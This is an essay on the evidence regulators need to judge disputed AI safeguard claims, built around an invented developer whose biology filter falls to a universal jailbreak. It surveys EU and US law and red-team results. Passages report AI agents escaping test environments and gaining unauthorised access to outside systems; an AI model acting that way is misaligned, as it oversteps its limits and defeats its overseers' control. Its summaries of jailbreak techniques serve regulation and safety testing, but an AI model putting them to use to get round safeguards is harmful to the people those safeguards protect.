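# The evidence a regulator needs to rule on disputed AI safeguard claims

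## Safeguard claims and the regulators who rule on them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but some of the information they can provide is dangerous. A model that can help a student through a virology course may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from causing or assisting serious harm, and publish claims about how good those safeguards are. Before 2026, regulators had little power to check such claims. The European Commission now has considerable power to do so, and a few US states have, or will soon have, narrower powers. When a developer and its critics disagree about a safeguard, an official may therefore have to decide who is right from the documents, data and test results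 in the record.

### How safeguards work, and how people break them

The innermost layer is in the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline. This refusal training stays with the model wherever it is used, but it makes refusal likely, not guaranteed. The model may answer a request it would normally decline if the request comes in a form unlike anything in the training examples.

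Developers surround the model with filters, which are usually smaller models that score how likely a piece of text is to concern, for example, making a biological weapon. One filter scores what the user types. Another scores what the model writes, often while the answer is still appearing, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. The developer sets that threshold, and the choice is partly commercial, because lowering it stops more dangerous answers but also blocks more working biologists. The developer can also change the threshold in an afternoon without changing the model, which matters when someone later asks what was running on a given day.

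Account monitoring is slower and works across conversations. Software and staff search for patterns, such as a user whose twenty harmless-looking questions add up to one dangerous procedure, and they suspend the account, sometimes after the answers have gone out. Restricted access works earlier, because the developer decides who gets the model or its riskier abilities. It might reserve detailed virology help for laboratories it has vetted. Keeping the model's weights secret also restricts access. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without filters and train it to stop refusing.

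Safeguard layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training stops 95 attacks in 100, and filters also stop 95 in 100. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in 400 gets past both, but if the same disguise works against both, one in 20 does. A regulator who sees only each layer's success rate can't tell which case applies.

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a safeguard by having people or programs try to defeat it. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story or a role-play, some put it into a cipher, and some are strings of near-gibberish that a search program found by trial and error. Most jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across most prohibited requests. It worries people far more because making a weapon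 involves many steps, and a novice with a reusable template doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one.

A jailbreak that other people can reproduce proves that the safeguard can be bypassed. If attackers search for a jailbreak and fail, the regulator learns only that those attackers did not find one with the time and access they had.

### An invented dispute

The following case is fiction, and so are the company, the model and the researchers in it.

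Pellworth, a large developer, releases a model called Pellworth 4 in Europe and the United States on 1 September 2026. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the law. In its report to the EU regulator and on its website, it states that its filters against biological-weapons misuse "meet the state of the art". In support, it says that contractors red-teamed the filters in August and found no universal jailbreak, but it gives no details of the test. Pellworth has also published a safety framework, a document setting out how it will manage severe risks. In it, Pellworth promises to restrict the model's biology answers within 48 hours if anyone confirms a universal jailbreak for biology.

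On 28 September three university researchers privately send Pellworth a universal jailbreak, a template that drew usable answers to 41 of 50 prohibited biology questions. Pellworth confirms it the same day. The researchers publish the finding, without the template, on 12 October. Pellworth replies the next day that it fixed the flaw on 9 October and that its rivals' filters do no better. The researchers doubt both claims, and a regulator must rule on them. The researchers can't see inside the new filter, and nobody has published a fair comparison with the rivals.

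### Three questions inside one dispute

In the dispute over whether the filters are any good, a regulator may face three questions rather than one, and the answers can conflict.

Whether Pellworth's claim was true depends on what "state of the art" means and on how other safeguards performed when Pellworth made the claim on 1 September. The Code of Practice places the state of the art at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. Pellworth's remark about rivals is relevant to the comparison if Pellworth can support it. The repair of 9 October cannot make the earlier claim true, but it matters to what the regulator should order now.

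Evidence about rivals' filters helps Pellworth much less on the separate question of whether its safeguard was legally adequate. If the same template defeats every filter on the market, Pellworth's may be as good as any and still let weapons advice through. Conversely, a rival might have a better filter while Pellworth's account monitoring and access limits keep the overall risk low. Pellworth's protection would then be good enough even though its boast was false.

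Pellworth promised in its own framework to impose restrictions within 48 hours, but it took eleven days to change anything. On the facts so far, that looks like a breach, however good its filters were. A developer with a vaguer framework could have done the same without breaking a promise, which is a weakness of judging companies by documents they write themselves.

The July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that has not passed, separates the last two questions more clearly than any other legislative draft. Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. For the very largest, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the protection was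 adequate. Mitigation is acceptable under the bill if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Because this test makes no comparison with rivals, Pellworth could fail it even if its safeguards matched its best competitor's, or pass with weaker safeguards because its model did more good.

### Who can rule, and where things stand

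| Law | Who would act on it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, frontier AI law | State authorities | Enacted |
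| US federal: FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposals only |

Only the EU regime clearly reaches all three questions. The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among them. The regime covers the truth of Pellworth's claim indirectly. The Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information, so Pellworth could be fined if it repeated a false claim in such an answer. The regime also covers the framework, because signatories of the Code commit to following theirs.

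The Commission has broad formal powers. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can investigate before it formally opens a case that may end in a fine. If it reaches preliminary findings against Pellworth, the company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing with evidence. In an emergency, the Commission can act without waiting for these steps and, on a provisional finding of infringement, order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

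The university researchers would find it harder than one might expect to bring the Pellworth dispute to the AI Office in Brussels. The office's whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers, which the researchers don't. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out a right to complain about a model's provider, but that right is for companies that build products on someone else's model. Anyone can use the general complaint tool, but it concerns AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so the researchers would probably have to frame their complaint around Pellworth's chatbot and not the model beneath it. They could also publish their findings and hope that the AI Office acts on them, which it is free to do.

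The AI Office has started to act, so far by requesting information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

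The closest thing to a first enforcement case concerns two incidents from the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and requested more. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes a dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Pellworth could not rely on that uncertainty, since its model is on sale and biological misuse is on the Commission's list.

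Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response. The same issue covers an open letter in which three civil-society groups and their co-signatories urge EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. Coverage up to early December mentions no fine and no ruling on a safeguard claim, so there is no precedent yet for a case like Pellworth's.

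*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes California's SB 53, by contrast, as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they disclose. The statute requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could use these requirements to challenge Pellworth's boast and its 48-hour promise, but they set no general standard for how strong a filter must be. Verification is also unfinished, as Singer and colleagues find that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

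No enforcement case under SB 53 appears to be public. The OpenAI hack did not lead to one because, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law didn't cover it. New York and Illinois have followed California's model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws with SB 53 as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

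At the federal level, there are many proposals but no law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

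*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as of 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally backed, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government-set standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so California and New York would probably still be able to regulate a company like Pellworth whichever proposal passed. None is likely to pass soon, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce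 any bill that it has not passed.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily pledged to the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor's report could become useful evidence, but it is not a ruling, and a pledge gives no outsider the right to demand one. Independence is also a concern, because all three federal proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Staff at the department's AI testing centre have had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

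### Five kinds of evidence

Whoever rules on Pellworth will need more than its public statements. Five kinds of material are the obvious candidates:

- Test protocols, the written plans of red-team tests, would show who attacked the filters in August, with what access, time and tools, and what counted as success.
- Raw results, meaning every attempt and output before anyone summarises them, would show how close the contractors came and whether someone wrote off a partial break as a failure.
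- Attack logs, which record attempts to defeat the safeguards while the model is in use and what the safeguards did, could reveal whether anyone else used the template before 9 October.
- Version histories, the dated record of every change to the model and its safeguards, would establish which filter was running on 1 September, which one the researchers broke and what Pellworth changed afterwards.
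- Incident data, covering actual harm as well as near misses that could have become serious incidents but did not, would help show whether the hole mattered outside a test.

All of this is in Pellworth's own files, and none of it can show whether the remark that rivals do no better is true. To check that, the regulator needs evidence about the rivals, which are not party to the dispute and have no particular reason to help.

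## Stating a safeguard claim so that evidence can settle it

Pellworth claims on its website that its filters "meet the state of the art", but doesn't specify which filters, on what date, against what sort of attacker or by what measure. A regulator therefore couldn't rule on the claim even with every log and test result in Pellworth's files. Depending on how the claim is read, Pellworth can rightly defend it by pointing to an advanced filtering method, and the researchers can rightly dispute it by pointing to the 41 answers they got.

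### What the phrase means in the Code

The Code of Practice defines best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best for assessing and mitigating those risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is at the forefront of the field. Providers have a duty to take "appropriate" measures, meaning measures that are suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. These may come from best practice, the state of the art or something newer than either. However, according to one of the Code's recitals, the opening statements that guide how to read the commitments, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

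Read literally, these definitions weaken Pellworth's favourite argument, that its rivals' filters do no better. Proving this would show that Pellworth matches what leading providers do, which is close to the definition of best practice, and the state of the art is supposed to go beyond that. Pellworth could answer that nothing better exists anywhere, in research or in use, so the state of the art and best practice are the same. That may be true, but it is a much bigger claim than the one about rivals, and the definitions don't clearly allow for it.

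The definitions also leave open whether to judge a method or its results. A filter built on last month's best paper is at the forefront of research in one sense, even if it performs badly on Pellworth's traffic. A carefully tuned older filter might stop more attacks. A regulator who hasn't chosen between these readings can't tell which evidence is relevant.

### Claims that records can settle

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out what a claim needs before anyone can check it. The main example is a firm whose AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". A claim like this is auditable, on Zhao's definition, when it specifies four things in advance:

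- the policy it refers to, and which version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, obtainable by the auditor, with the name of whoever writes each one
- the decision rule, which fixes what evidence leads to what verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be assessed, even before anyone examines the logs, because it gives no criteria for "safe". Checking the claim before the evidence is a practice from professional assurance work, where a practitioner accepts a job only after asking whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is available.

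The rewritten email claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent. This claim is narrower than the firm's original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. It also specifies three records, each written by a different system: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that every message must pass through.

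An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the auditor can establish from the records that the agent took at least one action in scope that broke the policy. It is supported if the auditor can establish from the records that they include every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. In the worked example, the agent emailed a press address after somebody clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the permission server holds no matching permission. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March, provided the server's log is complete. An incomplete log could be missing the entry for a valid permission. A storage migration destroyed the log for the hour when the agent sent another email, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

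A single unapproved email contradicts the claim that every email the agent sent in March had approval, but a log of a thousand approved emails isn't enough to support it. Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of March that leave exactly the same records. In one, every email had approval. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and didn't log it. An auditor reading only the agent's log can't tell which version happened, so any rule that returns "supported" will be wrong in one of them. Support therefore requires a record that would have shown the extra email. An unapproved email in the records is enough to contradict the claim because it exists in every version of March that fits those records.

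### From emails to jailbreaks

Zhao built this method for claims about what agents did, using invented records, and has not tested it in practice. Pellworth's claim is about what its filters would do if someone attacked them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for that kind of claim, drawn from a review of 74 publications. A robustness claim has to name the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions in which it should do so and the result that counts as acceptable. The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a stated amount of noise blurs the pictures. Passing that test doesn't show that the classifier would also be accurate on pictures taken in fog.

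Evidence can contradict the strict claim that "nobody can break this filter", but it can never support it. One working template refutes a claim that nobody can build a universal jailbreak. The firm with the email agent had a gateway that every message passed through, but there is no gateway through which every possible attack passes. As in the argument about two versions of March, a red-team report reads the same whether no jailbreak exists or the testers missed one.

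Pellworth could limit its claim to the test itself: "our contractors attacked the filters in August and found no universal jailbreak". Complete records could support that. But it would remain true after the researchers' template and any number of later ones, so the public would learn almost nothing from it about protection. A useful claim must fall between these two. It should specify what attackers with a stated amount of time and access can achieve, so that outsiders can refute it, and how much failed attacking counts as support. That threshold is a convention, and a regulator who adopts it should admit that "supported" now means "survived this much testing", which is weaker than what Zhao means by the word.

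Safeguards can also fail to different degrees. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a coding model in February, describes tests of a filter against misuse for hacking. Red-teamers got six sample requests and spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. They made 21 submissions, of which six worked on all the requests and another fourteen on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78 percent of requests with up to 200 tries at each.

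A filter sounds fairly strong if finding a complete jailbreak takes 229 hours on average, and weak if it takes ten. OpenAI concluded that bypassing this component took a high level of effort. The card also reports that the more skilled groups broke through faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found nothing, so the average depends as much on whom OpenAI hired as on the filter. The institute's 78 percent also needs careful interpretation. If all the requests were equally hard, a trick that worked on fewer than one attempt in a hundred would produce that figure, given 200 tries. That low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can retry freely, but it would matter a great deal to one whose account gets suspended after five blocked requests.

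Even "universal" is a threshold that somebody chose. OpenAI's testers had to break all six requests for a complete jailbreak. The researchers' template got answers to 41 of Pellworth's 50 questions. If six of those questions were drawn at random, the template would have gotten answers to all six only about 28% of the time, so under OpenAI's rule it would more often count as a partial jailbreak. Pellworth candidly confirmed the template as universal, but it could have disputed this, since its framework's 48-hour promise depends on that label.

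### Rewriting Pellworth's claim

Pellworth should begin by identifying the build of the input and output filters that its claim covers, their thresholds, and the version of the model they run with. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a case where the model version was unclear. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 with a much higher score on a reasoning benchmark. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that it had done further safety checks. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the new mode had been running on the new model all along. Including a build number with every claim would make such inferences unnecessary.

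The two parts of the claim need different time frames. A comparison with other filters makes sense only for a specific day, and 1 September is the obvious choice. Resistance to attack has to last as long as people are using the product, because someone using it in January needs protection from the attacks in use then. Pellworth could make that part of the claim for six months or until it changes the filters, whichever comes first.

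The claim also needs to specify the attacker, because "biological-weapons misuse" could involve a curious teenager or a state laboratory. The invented claim below assumes someone with basic scientific training and an ordinary paid account who wants to make a known pathogen. It also assumes that skilled people search for a jailbreak on this person's behalf, since jailbreak templates can be reused. The claim needs to limit how many hours they spend searching and how many times each question can be retried.

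The measure has to count wrongly blocked questions as well as dangerous answers, or a filter that refused everything would pass. Zhao illustrates this with a benchmark for detecting AI agents that have more permissions than they need. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, and without that comparison, the 0.654 scored by a serious set of rules would look like a good result.

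With these choices made, Pellworth's claim might read as follows. The numbers are invented, and their exact values matter less than choosing them beforehand.

| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| System | Filter build 4.0 with its release thresholds, running with Pellworth 4 in the chatbot and through the developer interface |
| Dates | Comparison with other filters: 1 September 2026. Resistance to attack: six months from that date, or until the filters change |
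| Threat | A person with basic scientific training and an ordinary account seeks help to make a known pathogen |
| Attacker effort | Up to 200 hours of work by a skilled team to find a template, then ten tries per question |
| Measure | Usable answers to 50 prohibited questions held by an outside laboratory, as graded by two biologists; wrongly blocked answers to 100 legitimate ones |
| Pass mark | At most 5 usable answers and at most 2 wrongly blocked |
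| Comparators | A list of rival filters and published methods, fixed in advance, none of which does better on the same test |
| Records and writers | Test protocol and raw results (each red team); questions and grades (the laboratory); version history (Pellworth's release system) |

The decision rule comes last. The claim is contradicted if any team within the effort limit gets more than five usable answers, if the filters wrongly block more than two legitimate ones, or if any listed comparator does better. It is supported if the filters stay within the limit on wrongful blocks, the comparator tests are complete, and five independent teams have each spent their full 200 hours and failed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the burden of proof determines which side loses. Five teams is a modest requirement. Even if all five fail, and they are a fair sample of skilled teams, a statistician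 can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 45 percent of such teams would succeed.

Under this rule, both sides' evidence has gaps. Pellworth's August test used only one group of contractors, so it could not have earned "supported" even without the researchers' findings. The researchers' 41 answers are far over the limit of five, but they used their own questions, so the laboratory would have to run the template on its set, against the September build. The researchers would also have to show that finding the template took no more than 200 hours. If it took 900, they have found a real weakness, but it does not contradict this claim. Academics who test safeguards should therefore keep dated notes of their hours and failed attempts, which many would not think to do.

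Pellworth published its vague sentence in September and everyone now knows about the template, so nobody can set the criteria without knowing some of the evidence. The AI Office could still hear both sides and decide what the claim means before it opened the raw results from August or tested any rival. That would at least stop either side from choosing the measure to suit numbers that only it had seen.

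### Awkward cases

Suppose Pellworth's filter is the best in the world, but a skilled team breaks it in an afternoon. A regulator should then report two separate findings, that the filter is better than its rivals and that it does not withstand skilled attack, rather than average them. In the Code's terms, the filter could be state of the art and still not be appropriate, because the recital's wording is "at least" the state of the art, which makes it a minimum. Pellworth might then have to add account checks or withhold the riskiest abilities. Its website would be accurate in the Code's sense but would mislead most readers, who take "state of the art" to mean strong.

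Suppose Pellworth adopts an unusual safeguard, dropping its output filter and instead vetting everyone who wants detailed virology help. In another recital, the Code's signatories agree that demonstrating equal or better safety through alternative, more efficient means should count as advancing the state of the art. Such safeguards should therefore be judged by their results rather than their methods. Red-teamers who receive vetted accounts from the company are already past the only barrier, so they will report that the safeguard does nothing. They need to start as strangers applying for access, so that the test measures what the vetting achieves. The recital gives less support to a provider whose unusual method is equally safe but costs more, because its wording also asks for efficiency.

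The last case is difficult because a filter that led the field on 1 September may trail it by March, either because rivals improved or because someone published a better attack. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence goes out of date after deployment for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the model or in the data it receives. Pellworth's dated comparison would remain true of September, but the sentence on its website is in the present tense and would become false once the filter fell behind. Under the Code, providers should also keep assessing and mitigating risk throughout a model's life, so Pellworth could have told the truth in September and still be in breach in March.

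### A dispute about where a condition sits in a table

A case from February 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's SB 53 had made such frameworks binding a month earlier, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

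The text at issue is a row in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its column of safeguards for High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, a model's ability to get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction.

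OpenAI replied that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguard. The system card calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it was always intended to mean that both capabilities had to be present. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

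The plainer reading of the framework favours the Midas Project. If OpenAI wanted the requirement to be conditional, it could have written the condition next to it, and it announced its reading in the same document that announced the model. OpenAI's reading does have some support. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the conditional risk is the only one in the row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address. A second table in the framework also lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities.

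The choice of reading very nearly decides the case. On the watchdog's reading, OpenAI's card comes close to contradicting a claim of compliance, because OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact and concedes in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. On OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company says it had no robust way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal safety group, and found that the model had not shown the ability. Yet in the card's section on hacking tests, OpenAI says the results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". This version of the claim cannot be settled because there is no agreed test for long-range autonomy and no pass mark.

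No regulator has publicly decided it either. Nolan reported in February that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after the Hugging Face hack. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the model behind the hack clearly did have long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The same article describes a new dispute over wording. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the "Critical" level. One test for that level is whether a model finds unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws in this hack might not fit that wording.

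OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), so a court may have to decide what a developer's safety wording meant.

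### Won't developers just pick easy criteria?

They might, and some evidence suggests that they do. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the new law. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, and the company's more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it complied. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original scaling policy, said that when crossing a threshold would force a company to slow down, its staff feel "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hasn't crossed it. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

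A claim can satisfy Zhao's four elements and still be too weak to be useful. For example, an auditor could check a claim that the filters resist one student for ten minutes. The assurance standard that Zhao borrows from also includes an assessment of whether the criteria are suitable, and a regulator has to make that assessment separately.

A lenient threshold is still useful if it is a number. xAI's framework said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. Outsiders could see at once that the model exceeded the threshold. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to coding models, a defence it could not have used if the rule had named the models it covered.

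The Code lets Pellworth choose its own test but not the meaning of "state of the art". If Pellworth specifies ten hours of attacker effort in its claim, evidence can show at most that the filters survive ten hours, and the regulator can ask whether the company's website claims more. The claim would also be widely recognized as weak, because the UK institute needed roughly ten hours to get past OpenAI's filter.

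Gallagher wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as in American accounting, where a private expert board writes the rules that companies' auditors apply and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, argues that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define good standards. He is probably right about lawmakers, but the two views can be combined. A law or code could require every safeguard claim to include the fields in the table above, which will not go out of date quickly. An outside technical body could set the minimum attacker effort and the pass marks, and revise them every few months as attacks improve. Until such a body exists, the AI Office could publish provisional minimums for biology.

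## Evidence of what other developers' safeguards achieve

Pellworth can't fill in the comparators row of its rewritten claim from its own files. It needs comparator evidence, which is any record of how well another developer's safeguard, or a published method, holds up against attack. Developers publish some of this evidence. A research paper may describe a filter in enough detail to copy, but the company may run something different in its product. System cards cover the product itself, but they tend to compare it with the company's own earlier products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, presents the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. The research nonprofit FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually make this kind of comparison. Such comparisons can show that a company's safeguards have improved, but not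 whether they are as strong as its rivals'.

Signatories of the Code give the AI Office full Model Reports. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office can compare several reports to see which methods the leading developers use, which is good evidence of best practice. The reports are weaker evidence of whose filter works best, because each developer chose its own test.

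### What Pellworth should have written down

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must do some of this comparison themselves. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on a best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative measure to meet its commitments must keep track of its justification for choosing that measure and give it to the AI Office on request. The signatory doesn't have to keep the material in one place and may compile it when the office asks.

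If the AI Office asks in November and receives a memo written that month, it learns what Pellworth can argue now. The office should also ask for emails, meeting notes and trial results from August, which would show what Pellworth had considered before release. The sentence on Pellworth's website also appears in its report to the regulator, which undercuts any reply that the sentence was only marketing and that Pellworth never relied on the state of the art to comply.

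Measure 10.1 doesn't prescribe what a justification contains. "We use input and output filters, as other leading developers do" would be a poor one, since at most it shows best practice. A good one might be a two-page note dated 20 August (the details are invented), recording that Pellworth tried both text filters and monitors that read the model's internal activity as it writes. The monitors caught more disguised requests but blocked 3 percent of legitimate virology questions, against 1 percent for the filters, so Pellworth chose the filters. In the note, staff list the papers and public tests they consulted and acknowledge that they found little about how rivals' filters perform in biology.

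With that note, a regulator could check the trial results, ask whether 3 percent was too many, and see that Pellworth called its filters state of the art while knowing little about other developers' filters. Measure 3.1 of the Code gives developers a starting point for the search by listing literature reviews and market analyses among the ways to gather information about a risk. But its example of a market analysis covers what other models can do, not how well their safeguards work.

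### Hours to a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems. In its safeguard tests, experts pose as attackers, and AISI measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak that gets forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, in which experts sought help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards, because a publicly known trick still worked. The later system required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

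AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) still described major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested. Pellworth's remark that its rivals do no better is therefore true in the sense that every developer's safeguards break, but the 40-fold difference shows why that isn't a very informative comparison.

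A regulator can't use the AISI figures to determine which developer is ahead. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its chart, and it writes that it does not mean to compare specific models or developers. The figures also depend heavily on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a single model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The strength of a rival's hacking filter therefore doesn't indicate the strength of its biology filter. Nor can a regulator infer strong safeguards from a model's capability, because AISI found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack in data from a public attack competition.

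Comparisons over time are risky even when the same institute does the testing. AISI needed about ten hours to break the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and The Decoder reports that AISI needed six for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI's safeguards may have become weaker, or the testers may have improved with practice. The jailbreaks also differed in quality, since only the later one worked on every request in its test.

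### The same attacks on four companies

FAR.AI ran a test in the summer of 2026 that names the companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team broke jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-plays, false claims of authority and ciphers. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model, using eight requests in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), and dropped those that failed on more than half. An attack that survived a further round counted as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75 percent of an area's 72 requests.

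| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
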